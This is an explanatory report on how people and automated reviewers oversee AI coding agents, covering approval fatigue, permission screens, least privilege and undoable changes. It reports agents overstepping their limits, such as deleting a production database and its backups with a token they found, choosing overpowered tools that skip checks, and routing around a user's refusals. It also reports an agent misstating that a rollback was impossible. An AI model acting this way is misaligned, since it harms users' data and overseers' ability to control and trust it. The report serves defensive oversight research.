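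Developers who carefully review an agent's code aren't necessarily as careful when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent did so. Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

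Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more. Another security briefing probably won't do much to reduce approval fatigue.

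*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do. More informative prompts could help in those 31 cases, but not when users have turned prompts off.

### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study, and they worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the test. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ever ran.

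The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out the rest:

| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

In this test, the automated reviewer caught 937 commands and missed 116. People caught only 6 of the ones it missed, so also requiring a person to approve every command would have raised the total only to 943.

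The testers' refusal rate also fell, from about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

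The test has other weaknesses. The testers had nothing to lose, because the projects weren't theirs. Someone whose own customer database was at risk would probably look harder. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

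These problems make 13.6 percent a poor estimate of how often a worried professional would catch a dangerous command, but they are less likely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant approval, but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, also asks for more independent confirmation of a separate result, in which all 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions failed. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

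People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of those that went too far.

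They had an easier job than Anthropic's testers because the descriptions were in plain language, there were only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the prompts contained a problem. Some of the unrequested actions were also so harmless that approving them was hardly a mistake. For example, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. How often people refuse bad actions evidently depends on what they are shown and how much they have to review, so neither experiment's refusal rate would apply everywhere.

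Yan also tested two ways to reduce the number of prompts. In one, a model approved eight routine actions and asked people about the other ten. People blocked 53.9 percent of the unrequested actions, so the shorter list didn't help, perhaps because 18 prompts were too few to tire anyone.

A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when asked. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so assignment to it wasn't fully random. Still, the result suggests that people who write their own rules may not be well protected by them.

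### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session had done, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm grade of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm of grade 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. These users had their own work at stake, which addresses the most obvious objection to the test with paid testers.

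But users chose which mode to work in. A programmer may keep manual approval because she is working on a live system, in which case the extra harm would come from the type of work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, the share of harmful ones would look lower in that mode even if its users were no safer.

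### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic introduced the automated reviewer as "auto mode" on March 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the software first applies the user's own rules, except very broad ones such as permission to run any Python program. It then allows most actions that only read files and most edits inside the project folder. A separate model checks nearly everything else, including most shell commands.

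Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the case more carefully and makes the final decision. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent.

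The reviewing model has to judge whether the user authorized the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with her task. Suppose she asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), and it tries to delete branches on a shared server. The reviewing model should block this, because she may have meant only the copies on her own computer. To lift a block, she has to name both the action and its target, and her approval normally covers that action only once.

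When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. She can also approve a blocked action from a list, or write a rule that certain commands always require her approval. If the reviewer doesn't reach a decision, the action doesn't run.

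Anthropic tested an early version of the reviewer model on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the reviewer let 17 percent through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved.

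### Limits that the user never stated

An independent test found much higher miss rates on vague requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it may delete only her own. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54 percent of the actions that exceeded the intended limits, Qwen Code's 80 percent and Codex's 93 percent. The Claude Code figure is based on only 24 actions.

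The reviewers could hardly have recognized most of the actions that went too far, because 132 of the 143 broke limits that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. But when Yang and colleagues added a statement of the missing limits to the request, the reviewers approved only 8 to 26 percent of the actions that went too far, and they also blocked fewer legitimate ones. Agents that had the statement from the start proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

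This is a good argument for involving the user, since only she knows whose files she meant. It is a weaker argument for approval prompts, because she can state the limit once at the start instead of checking every request against it. However, the researchers' statements were always complete because they had the answer key. A real user may forget a limit until she sees the agent about to cross it.

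In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorized but approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the damage seemed limited or reversible. Companies that sort actions into tiers by reversibility could make the same mistake, because a user may have forbidden an action for reasons unrelated to whether she could undo it.

Clear instructions also can't make up for missing facts. Suppose the retailer's employee tells her agent to delete only true duplicates. Anthropic doesn't show Claude Code's reviewer what the agent's tools return, which keeps hostile text in a file from misleading the reviewer. The reviewer would therefore receive the employee's instruction and the request to delete record 48213, but not the two birth dates in the database that show there are two Peter Novaks.

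Research conflicts on whether reviewers should see tool results and the agent's own messages. Yang and colleagues gave several models the same test, with clearly stated limits, and found that tool results cut the miss rate for cancelling jobs identified only by a number from 60 to 4 percent. But Anthropic's reviewer did worse on the company's test of overeager actions when it received both tool results and the agent's messages. The messages may have caused this, since they can make a bad action sound reasonable.

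### From option to default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan by November 12. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organizations using the configuration for US health-privacy law.

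Cursor, a rival coding tool, has also made an automated reviewer the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, who both helped develop the product, report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 percent of chats are interrupted at least once. These figures measure how often the reviewer interrupts people, not how much harm it prevents.

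Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves instead of relying on auto mode. It also says that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The advice makes sense because high-stakes changes may be few enough to read properly. But a default also applies to people who never see the advice. A company that wants to follow it should write a rule requiring a person's approval for commands that make these changes. The rule still applies in auto mode.

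### Attention as a limited budget

A reviewer with 100 minutes a day can spend two minutes on each of 50 requests, but only 12 seconds on each of 500. Sending her more requests can therefore make her worse at noticing the dangerous ones.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation published in June 2026. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, C. After that, each additional review lowers her reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 percent:

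reliability after n reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 60 percent of the dangerous actions at her 45th review and 20 percent from the 65th onward. Turan applied this to 125 agent actions that a program had scored for risk. Actions above a chosen score went to the reviewer, and the rest ran unchecked. The fewest dangerous actions got through, 42 percent, when she reviewed 64 percent of the 125 actions. When she reviewed all 125, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through.

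The simulation used no human reviewers, and Turan states that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. It also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so the 64 percent figure doesn't suit ordinary work. The simulation mainly shows that the best number of requests depends on how quickly a reviewer tires, which a company would have to measure.

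Here is an illustration with rates closer to those in Anthropic's test. Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions, 10 of them dangerous. A tired reviewer who sees all 500 and catches 5 percent of the dangerous ones stops

10 × 0.05 = 0.5

on average. Now suppose software selects 50 actions for her, including 8 of the dangerous ones, and she catches 17 percent because she is fresher. She stops

8 × 0.17 = 1.36

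That is nearly three times as many, even though two dangerous actions now run without any check. The gain depends entirely on her paying more attention. If she still caught only 5 percent, she would stop 0.4, slightly fewer than before. The shorter list is an improvement only if she catches more than 6.25 percent of the dangerous actions on it. Yan's participants didn't do better with fewer prompts, so a company shouldn't assume that she will.

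Even 1.36 out of 10 is a poor result. If the software blocked the 50 selected actions instead of asking about them, it would stop all 8 dangerous ones and 42 harmless ones. Someone would then have to decide which of the 42 to release. If she approved the blocked actions as readily as Anthropic's testers approved their prompts, she would still let most of the dangerous ones run. Fewer blocked actions would reach her if the agent first looked for a safer way to do the work, as Claude Code does.

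Companies can also save reviewers' attention by confining the agent to an isolated workspace where its commands can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figures showing that letting Claude Code run commands without asking inside such a workspace cut approval prompts by 84 percent. That reduction would turn 500 prompts into 80, giving the reviewer with 100 minutes 75 seconds for each.

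## Screens and checkpoints that help a person judge

More time per request helps a reviewer only if the screen shows her what will change, whether the change fits what she asked for, whether anyone can undo it, and what else she could choose. A prompt like "Remove 1,200 duplicates?" doesn't show her all of this.

Suppose the birth dates differ in 37 of the retailer's 1,200 pairs of customer records. An approval screen that covers all four points might look like this:

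| Question | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| What will change? | The agent will delete 1,200 customer records and their order histories. Birth dates match in 1,163 pairs and differ in 37, including Peter Novak (born 1961) and Peter Novak (born 1994). |
| Does it fit your request? | You wrote: "Remove the duplicates and email the affected customers." The 37 pairs may be different people. |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, for 30 days, from a backup on separate storage that staff last tested on Monday. This approval doesn't cover the emails, which nobody can unsend. |
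| What else can you do? | Delete only the 1,163, look through the 37, archive all 1,200 instead of deleting them, or stop the job. |

She can probably read this in under a minute, and she saves the younger Novak's record if she deletes only the 1,163. One screen also replaces up to 1,200 separate prompts.

### What will change

The facts on the screen should come from the database and the pending command, because an agent's description of its own work can be wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use three existing agents. The most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it had carried out. In a travel-planning task, for example, the agent listed July 4 as the start date but had selected July 9, so someone who checked only the list would have missed the error.

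For their October 2026 study, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 62.6 percent had doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. Yet people often look at only part of a permission request. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 31.8 percent said they check which file the request names and 25.2 percent said they focus on the command or title. The number of doubtful pairs therefore belongs near the top of the screen, where someone who skims will see it.

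Almost all of them (98.1 percent) were more willing to grant a request if the agent would only read data, even though reading can expose private information. In Yan's simulated day of errands, 12 of the 34 people who approved every action let the agent read their recent bank transactions, which the task didn't require. A screen should list the data an agent will read as clearly as the data it will delete.

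### Whether it fits the request

An action can look harmless and still break a limit that the user set earlier. In the invoice example from the section on irreversibility, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases and tested it in a November 2026 study.

Their screen quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact file and recipient. A statement just above the buttons summarizes the relevant history: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind this statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so she has to compare it with the instruction herself.

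The researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four screens, with 20 people on each. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in all:

| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
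| Details, original instruction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points in favor of the new screen could be due to chance, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People decided about five seconds faster with the new screen than with the log.

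The new screen roughly doubled the time per decision compared with the short description. For a reviewer with 50 requests a day, that would add about 14 minutes, which seems worthwhile to halve the bad approvals. With 500 requests, it would add more than two hours, and she would probably start skimming.

Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests. That screen was no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either one. People could also do worse in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are forbidden and they get used to saying yes.

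The volunteers always saw correct statements, but a real product needs software that can work out the consequence. Hossain and colleagues tested their software separately on 120 forbidden actions. It flagged 107 of them (89.2 percent), missed seven, and reported that it had too little evidence to judge the other six. It also wrongly flagged five of 120 legitimate actions.

The researchers then had the software block whatever it flagged or couldn't judge, without asking anyone. This reduced the number of runs under attack in which one agent carried out forbidden actions from 52 to 6 out of 120. The number of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The people and the software judged different cases, so their error rates aren't directly comparable. Still, there is little reason to ask a person about a violation that software can recognize. A person is more useful when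 the software can't judge a case, provided that the screen shows which evidence is missing.

A screen like this can also mislead. If the software wrongly traces the attachment to the summary totals, the reviewer will see a confident statement that everything is fine. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people would notice the error.

### Deciding in advance what fits

A user could instead write rules beforehand about which kinds of action she wants. In Yan's experiment, people who did this blocked only 39.6 percent of the actions that went beyond the request, about 20 percentage points less than people who decided on each action individually (interval from 8 to 32). They also blocked a smaller share than people who decided only on the actions an automated reviewer passed on to them, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple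 comparisons.

The rules themselves let through few of the unrequested actions. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 that ran under this design, because most of their rules required the agent to ask. They approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40.3 percent among people who had to review every action.

Some of that difference arises because people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts, which left the more permissive people to answer them. But this can't explain all of it, since the group blocked fewer actions even counting those that "never" stopped. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan's experiment can't test this.

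Private data is the clearest example. Every attempt to read it went beyond the request, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing useful. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". If all 35 had chosen "never", they would have blocked 36 more actions and raised the group's rate to about 54 percent, the same as with automated review. But they couldn't have known in advance that every attempt would go beyond the request, and in real use an agent sometimes needs to read a private message. Across all four categories, "never" also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

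Writing rules didn't reliably save time either. Including setup time, people spent an average of 129 seconds on decisions with the rules, 142 seconds when approving everything and 120 seconds with automated review. People in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control. A company's new permission screen could therefore get good ratings in a staff survey even if it protects staff poorly.

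### Whether anyone can undo it

Programmers already think about recovery when an agent asks for permission to act. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 percent of respondents were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and one interviewee relied on backups to recover from mistakes. The researchers recommend that permission prompts show whether the action is reversible and how to reverse it.

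That line on the screen is useful only if it is true. Replit's agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, and PocketOS lost its backups along with its live data. The software should look up where the backup is and when someone last restored from it, instead of asking the agent. If it can't find out, it should display "unknown", which a careful reviewer will treat as "no".

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to review them properly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

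Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these classifications, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand. They checked the method against internal data where possible. But Claude classified each call without the later steps, and it often couldn't distinguish real actions from tests. It could easily have classified a deletion as reversible because its input didn't show that the backup was gone.

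In this sample, 0.8 percent is still about 8,000 actions. For an agent that makes 500 tool calls a day, it would be four. A reviewer with 100 minutes could spend 25 minutes on each of the four, compared with 12 seconds each if she had to approve all 500. But this works only if the software picks out the right four, because nobody would check the others before they ran.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by an undo button. This suits archiving a newsletter but not sending the retailer's 1,200 emails, which would go out if the employee was away during the countdown.

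### What else she could choose

A reviewer offered only "yes" and "no" often wants a different option. She may want the agent to do part of the job, do it differently, or explain itself first. A "no" is also ambiguous, because agents usually look for another way to finish the task. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by other means. The programmer couldn't tell whether the new method was consistent with the refusals.

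Suppose the retailer's employee refuses to let the agent delete the younger Novak's record, and the agent merges it into his father's instead. The agent hasn't repeated the action she refused, but the son's order history is just as hard to find. Salerno and colleagues want software to distinguish refusing a single action from ruling out an entire approach. She could then choose between "don't delete this record" and "don't combine these two customers by any method". The broader refusal is harder to enforce, because software has to recognize every action that would have the same result.

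The opposite choice is to stop permission requests with "always allow". Some software also uses past answers to predict what a user would approve. But a user who said yes 40 times may have been tired or in a hurry. One interviewee read the requests with concern at first, then "stopped caring" because they all looked alike. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as consent to future requests.

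Yan is more optimistic and proposes that after several approvals the software could suggest a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. That is safer than inferring the rule silently, but the confirmation is one more prompt she can approve without reading. It would help to show her some actions the rule would have allowed last week.

A user has the most options before the agent starts. In plan review, the agent lists the steps it intends to take, and the user can change them or reject the whole plan. The retailer's agent might propose to match customers by name and address and delete the newer record in each pair. An employee who knows that families share addresses could add birth dates to the rule, which would exclude all 37 doubtful pairs at once. She couldn't find a mistyped record number this way, because the plan doesn't include record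 numbers. The agent may also depart from the plan, so she still needs to see the final list.

Sometimes the agent itself stops to ask the person for input. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 pauses by Claude Code. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of pauses. Another 13 percent were to clarify a vague request, and 11 percent were to get approval before acting. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

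This is encouraging because a question at the right moment saves the user from watching everything. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. An agent also can't ask about a problem it hasn't noticed, so if it takes the two Novaks for one man, it has no reason to stop.

### Checking partway through

On a long job, the user also has to decide how often to check the AI's work. If she waits until the end, an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it, but checking every step could take about as much effort as doing the work herself. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a scheduling problem, weighing the time each check takes against the time it saves in finding errors and repeating steps.

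A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake spoils every later step. Step k then needs repeating if it or any earlier step went wrong, which has probability 1 − pᵏ. Over n steps, the expected number to repeat is

(1 − p) + (1 − p²) + … + (1 − pⁿ)

With p = 0.9 and ten steps, this comes to 4.1. If she checks after step five and has any mistake corrected there, it falls to 2.6. At 20 seconds a step, the extra check saves about 30 seconds of repeated work, so it pays if it takes less than that. With p = 0.99, it would save only about five seconds. (This leaves out the time she spends locating the error, which an earlier check also shortens, and the chance that a repeated step goes wrong again.)

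Zhou and colleagues tested their full model with 48 people from a university community. The participants supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task once with checks at the points the model chose and once with a check only at the end. Tasks with the intermediate checks took 13.5 percent less time on average, 229 seconds instead of 265, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred having those checks.

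The time saved depended on when the agent made its mistake. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29 percent when the agent went wrong early and 2 percent when it went wrong in the middle. When the mistake came late, they added 4.5 percent, because the user had spent time checking several correct steps. This is another reason to review the plan, where many of the earliest mistakes begin.

Six of the seven tasks each person did contained a mistake, so the study doesn't show how people behave when mistakes are rare. It also can't compare intermediate checks with approving every step, because no group did the latter. And a schedule that saves time may not prevent harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions require a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent is. In the retailer's job, the most important checks come just before the deletions and before the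 emails, even if they save no time.

### Stepping in while the agent works

Experienced Claude Code users are about twice as likely as new ones to let the agent run without approval prompts, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic found that interruptions rose with experience from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. These figures date from before Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default, so users then had to choose to work without prompts.

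Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift to active monitoring. That is plausible, and in a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 percent of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. Claude classified 32 percent as supplying missing technical information or corrections, and 17 percent as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much.

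Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because such rules would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence on fatigue supports this, but the autonomy study didn't measure how much harm the interruptions prevented. Interrupting an agent also can't recall an email it has already sent.

Watching is even less practical with agents that work indefinitely. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced agents for "ongoing responsibilities". *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes these agents, called "dots", as working inside ChatGPT, where they remember context and keep working over time. Users will often be asleep or busy when such an agent reaches a consequential action, so it needs a way to hold that action while it continues its other work.

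OpenAI uses isolated workspaces, automatic review, monitoring and other controls for the persistent agents it runs internally. Those safeguards don't determine when a customer's dot must wait for its user. A customer can test this safely by asking the agent to get approval before it emails the customer's own second address, then leaving the request unanswered overnight. If the agent has sent the email by morning, it didn't wait for approval and shouldn't have access to anyone else's address.

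## What an agent can reach, and how its changes are recorded and undone

If a company doubts that its agent will wait for approval, it can remove the access the agent needs to act. An agent without a working password for the live database can't delete anything there, so nobody has to review a deletion request when they're tired.

An instruction is weaker protection because the model has to follow it every time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the April 2026 study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, found 56 reports in which a model hadn't followed the user's instructions. In 28 of them, the software had condensed a long session and dropped the instruction from the material the model was working from, a problem that a better model alone can't fix.

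An access limit could have prevented the PocketOS deletion. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misinterpreted a routine task and that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by Railway, the agent found a token, a string that works like a password, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. Railway also offered tokens for a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process didn't make it obvious which one to pick. The same command would have failed with a token for the test environment only.

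### Only the access the task needs

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access that its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this at several levels. In the retailer's job, the agent needs a tool for comparing records but not one for issuing refunds, and it doesn't need the delete tool while it is comparing. When it deletes, it should be able to reach only the records on the final list. A query should return birth dates without card numbers. If the agent passes part of the work to a second agent, that agent should get only the access its part requires.

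Companies rarely limit access to what is needed, even for people and ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis in which accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions, and another that found excess permissions in 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. Excess access goes unnoticed as long as nobody uses it, unlike missing access, which usually produces an error message the same day.

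An agent with more power than a task requires may well use it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could all do the job, three of them with far more power than it required. In one task, a user wants to change an employee's manager in the staff records. The agent can use the normal personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people, or write directly to the database and skip the checks. Six of the models used an overpowered tool in more than 30 percent of tasks before they had tried all the ordinary ones.

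Temporary errors made agents choose overpowered tools more often. GPT-5.2 chose one first in only 5 tasks, but in 13 tasks it switched to one after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce these choices. One small model became much safer on a standard test of such requests, but its rate of choosing overpowered tools rose from 50 to 61 percent.

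Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a label to each tool showing how powerful it was. The labels reduced premature use of overpowered tools by up to 19 percentage points, but most models still turned to those tools after trying all the ordinary ones. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least access possible. For the model that improved most, the share of tasks completed without an overpowered tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 percent. Almost half the tasks were still not completed that way, so a company should remove an unnecessary tool if it can, rather than label it.

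Users may switch off limits that are too tight. In one of the 290 reports, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring how often a limit blocks legitimate work and how much it burdens users, as well as how many attacks it stops.

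### Read-only access, test data and passwords

An agent with read-only access to a customer table can't change the data, but if it can also send email, it can disclose the whole table. The company therefore has to assess the two permissions together.

Keeping test and live data separate lets an agent make mistakes without damaging live records. SaaStr's staff assumed they had this separation on Replit, but they didn't. If the test data is copied from the live data, separation still doesn't protect customers' privacy, because a leak of the copy exposes the same information. Invented records avoid that problem, but they may lack unusual cases, such as a father and son with the same name.

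Credentials that expire limit the time in which a mistake or theft can cause harm. In May 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other national security agencies recommended replacing permanent passwords and keys with ones that expire when the job is complete. A token left on a disk for months would then be useless to an agent that came across it. But expiry would not prevent damage done in nine seconds, because any useful token lasts much longer than that, so the token's permissions also have to be narrow.

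A person can also enter the most sensitive details herself. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* describes an early 2025 demonstration of OpenAI's agent Operator, which switched to a "takeover mode" when a site needed a login or payment details. The user typed them in and the agent continued. She doesn't have to give the agent her password this way, but once she has logged in, the agent may be able to do anything the account allows, so she still needs a spending limit or a separate confirmation before it buys something.

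### How to make a change reversible

Some actions have to stay within the agent's reach, or it would be useless. For those, a company can arrange the work so that a mistake stays repairable for as long as possible:

| Step | What happens | What it can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Software lists the changes without making them | Data the agent has already disclosed while preparing the list |
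| Snapshot | Software saves the current state | Anything people add after the snapshot |
| Staged change | The agent's edits wait in a separate area, and the live data stays as it was | Effects outside that area, such as a payment |
| Delayed sending | Messages wait in an outbox, where someone can cancel them | Messages that recipients have already read |
| Commit | A person or a rule makes the staged changes live | What customers do because of a wrong change before anyone notices |
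| Rollback | Software restores the snapshot | Disclosed data, read messages and legitimate changes made since the snapshot |

A rollback can do damage. If the retailer takes a snapshot on Monday, notices a bad deletion on Wednesday and restores everything, it recovers the deleted records but loses two days of orders. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a better method for databases, which is to create a second database with the data as it stood at a chosen moment. Staff can then copy over only what is missing. The guide also warns that a backup is unverified until someone has restored it.

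At Railway, whether a deletion could be undone depended on how the request arrived. Someone who deleted a storage volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the company's programming interface (API), which agents tend to use, took effect immediately. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, about a volume deleted on April 13, 2026, an employee told the customer that such a deletion was permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

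Railway could rescue PocketOS because it kept separate disaster backups at another site. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Another customer, who had deleted data inside a database but not the volume, asked for the same rescue and learned that this was a very different case (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). Users of snapshots should know which kinds of loss they cover.

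### What 290 reports of damaged files show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected its reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Of these reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused harm.

Some reports had more than one cause. The model contributed to 168 reports, for example by deleting files when the user had asked it to rename them. The software around the model contributed to 218, often because a rule blocked one command but allowed another with the same effect. User review contributed to 105, including the 80 reports with automatic approval and the 31 with uninformative prompts described earlier, so six reports must involve both.

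Among the harmful cases where the outcome was known, 40 percent involved some permanent loss and another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair. In 68 percent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

These figures don't give a failure rate, because people don't file reports about sessions that end without damage. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a lost draft, so the reports may overstate the share of accidents that cause permanent loss. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Gemini in 32, but this may only mean that more people use Claude Code or that its users report more problems.

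The researchers also built a file system called YoloFS, which controls what a command does to files instead of judging the command's wording. It holds every change in a staging area and takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what changed and return to an earlier state. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS stops the agent at sensitive files until the user allows or denies access. At the end, only the user can commit or discard the remaining changes.

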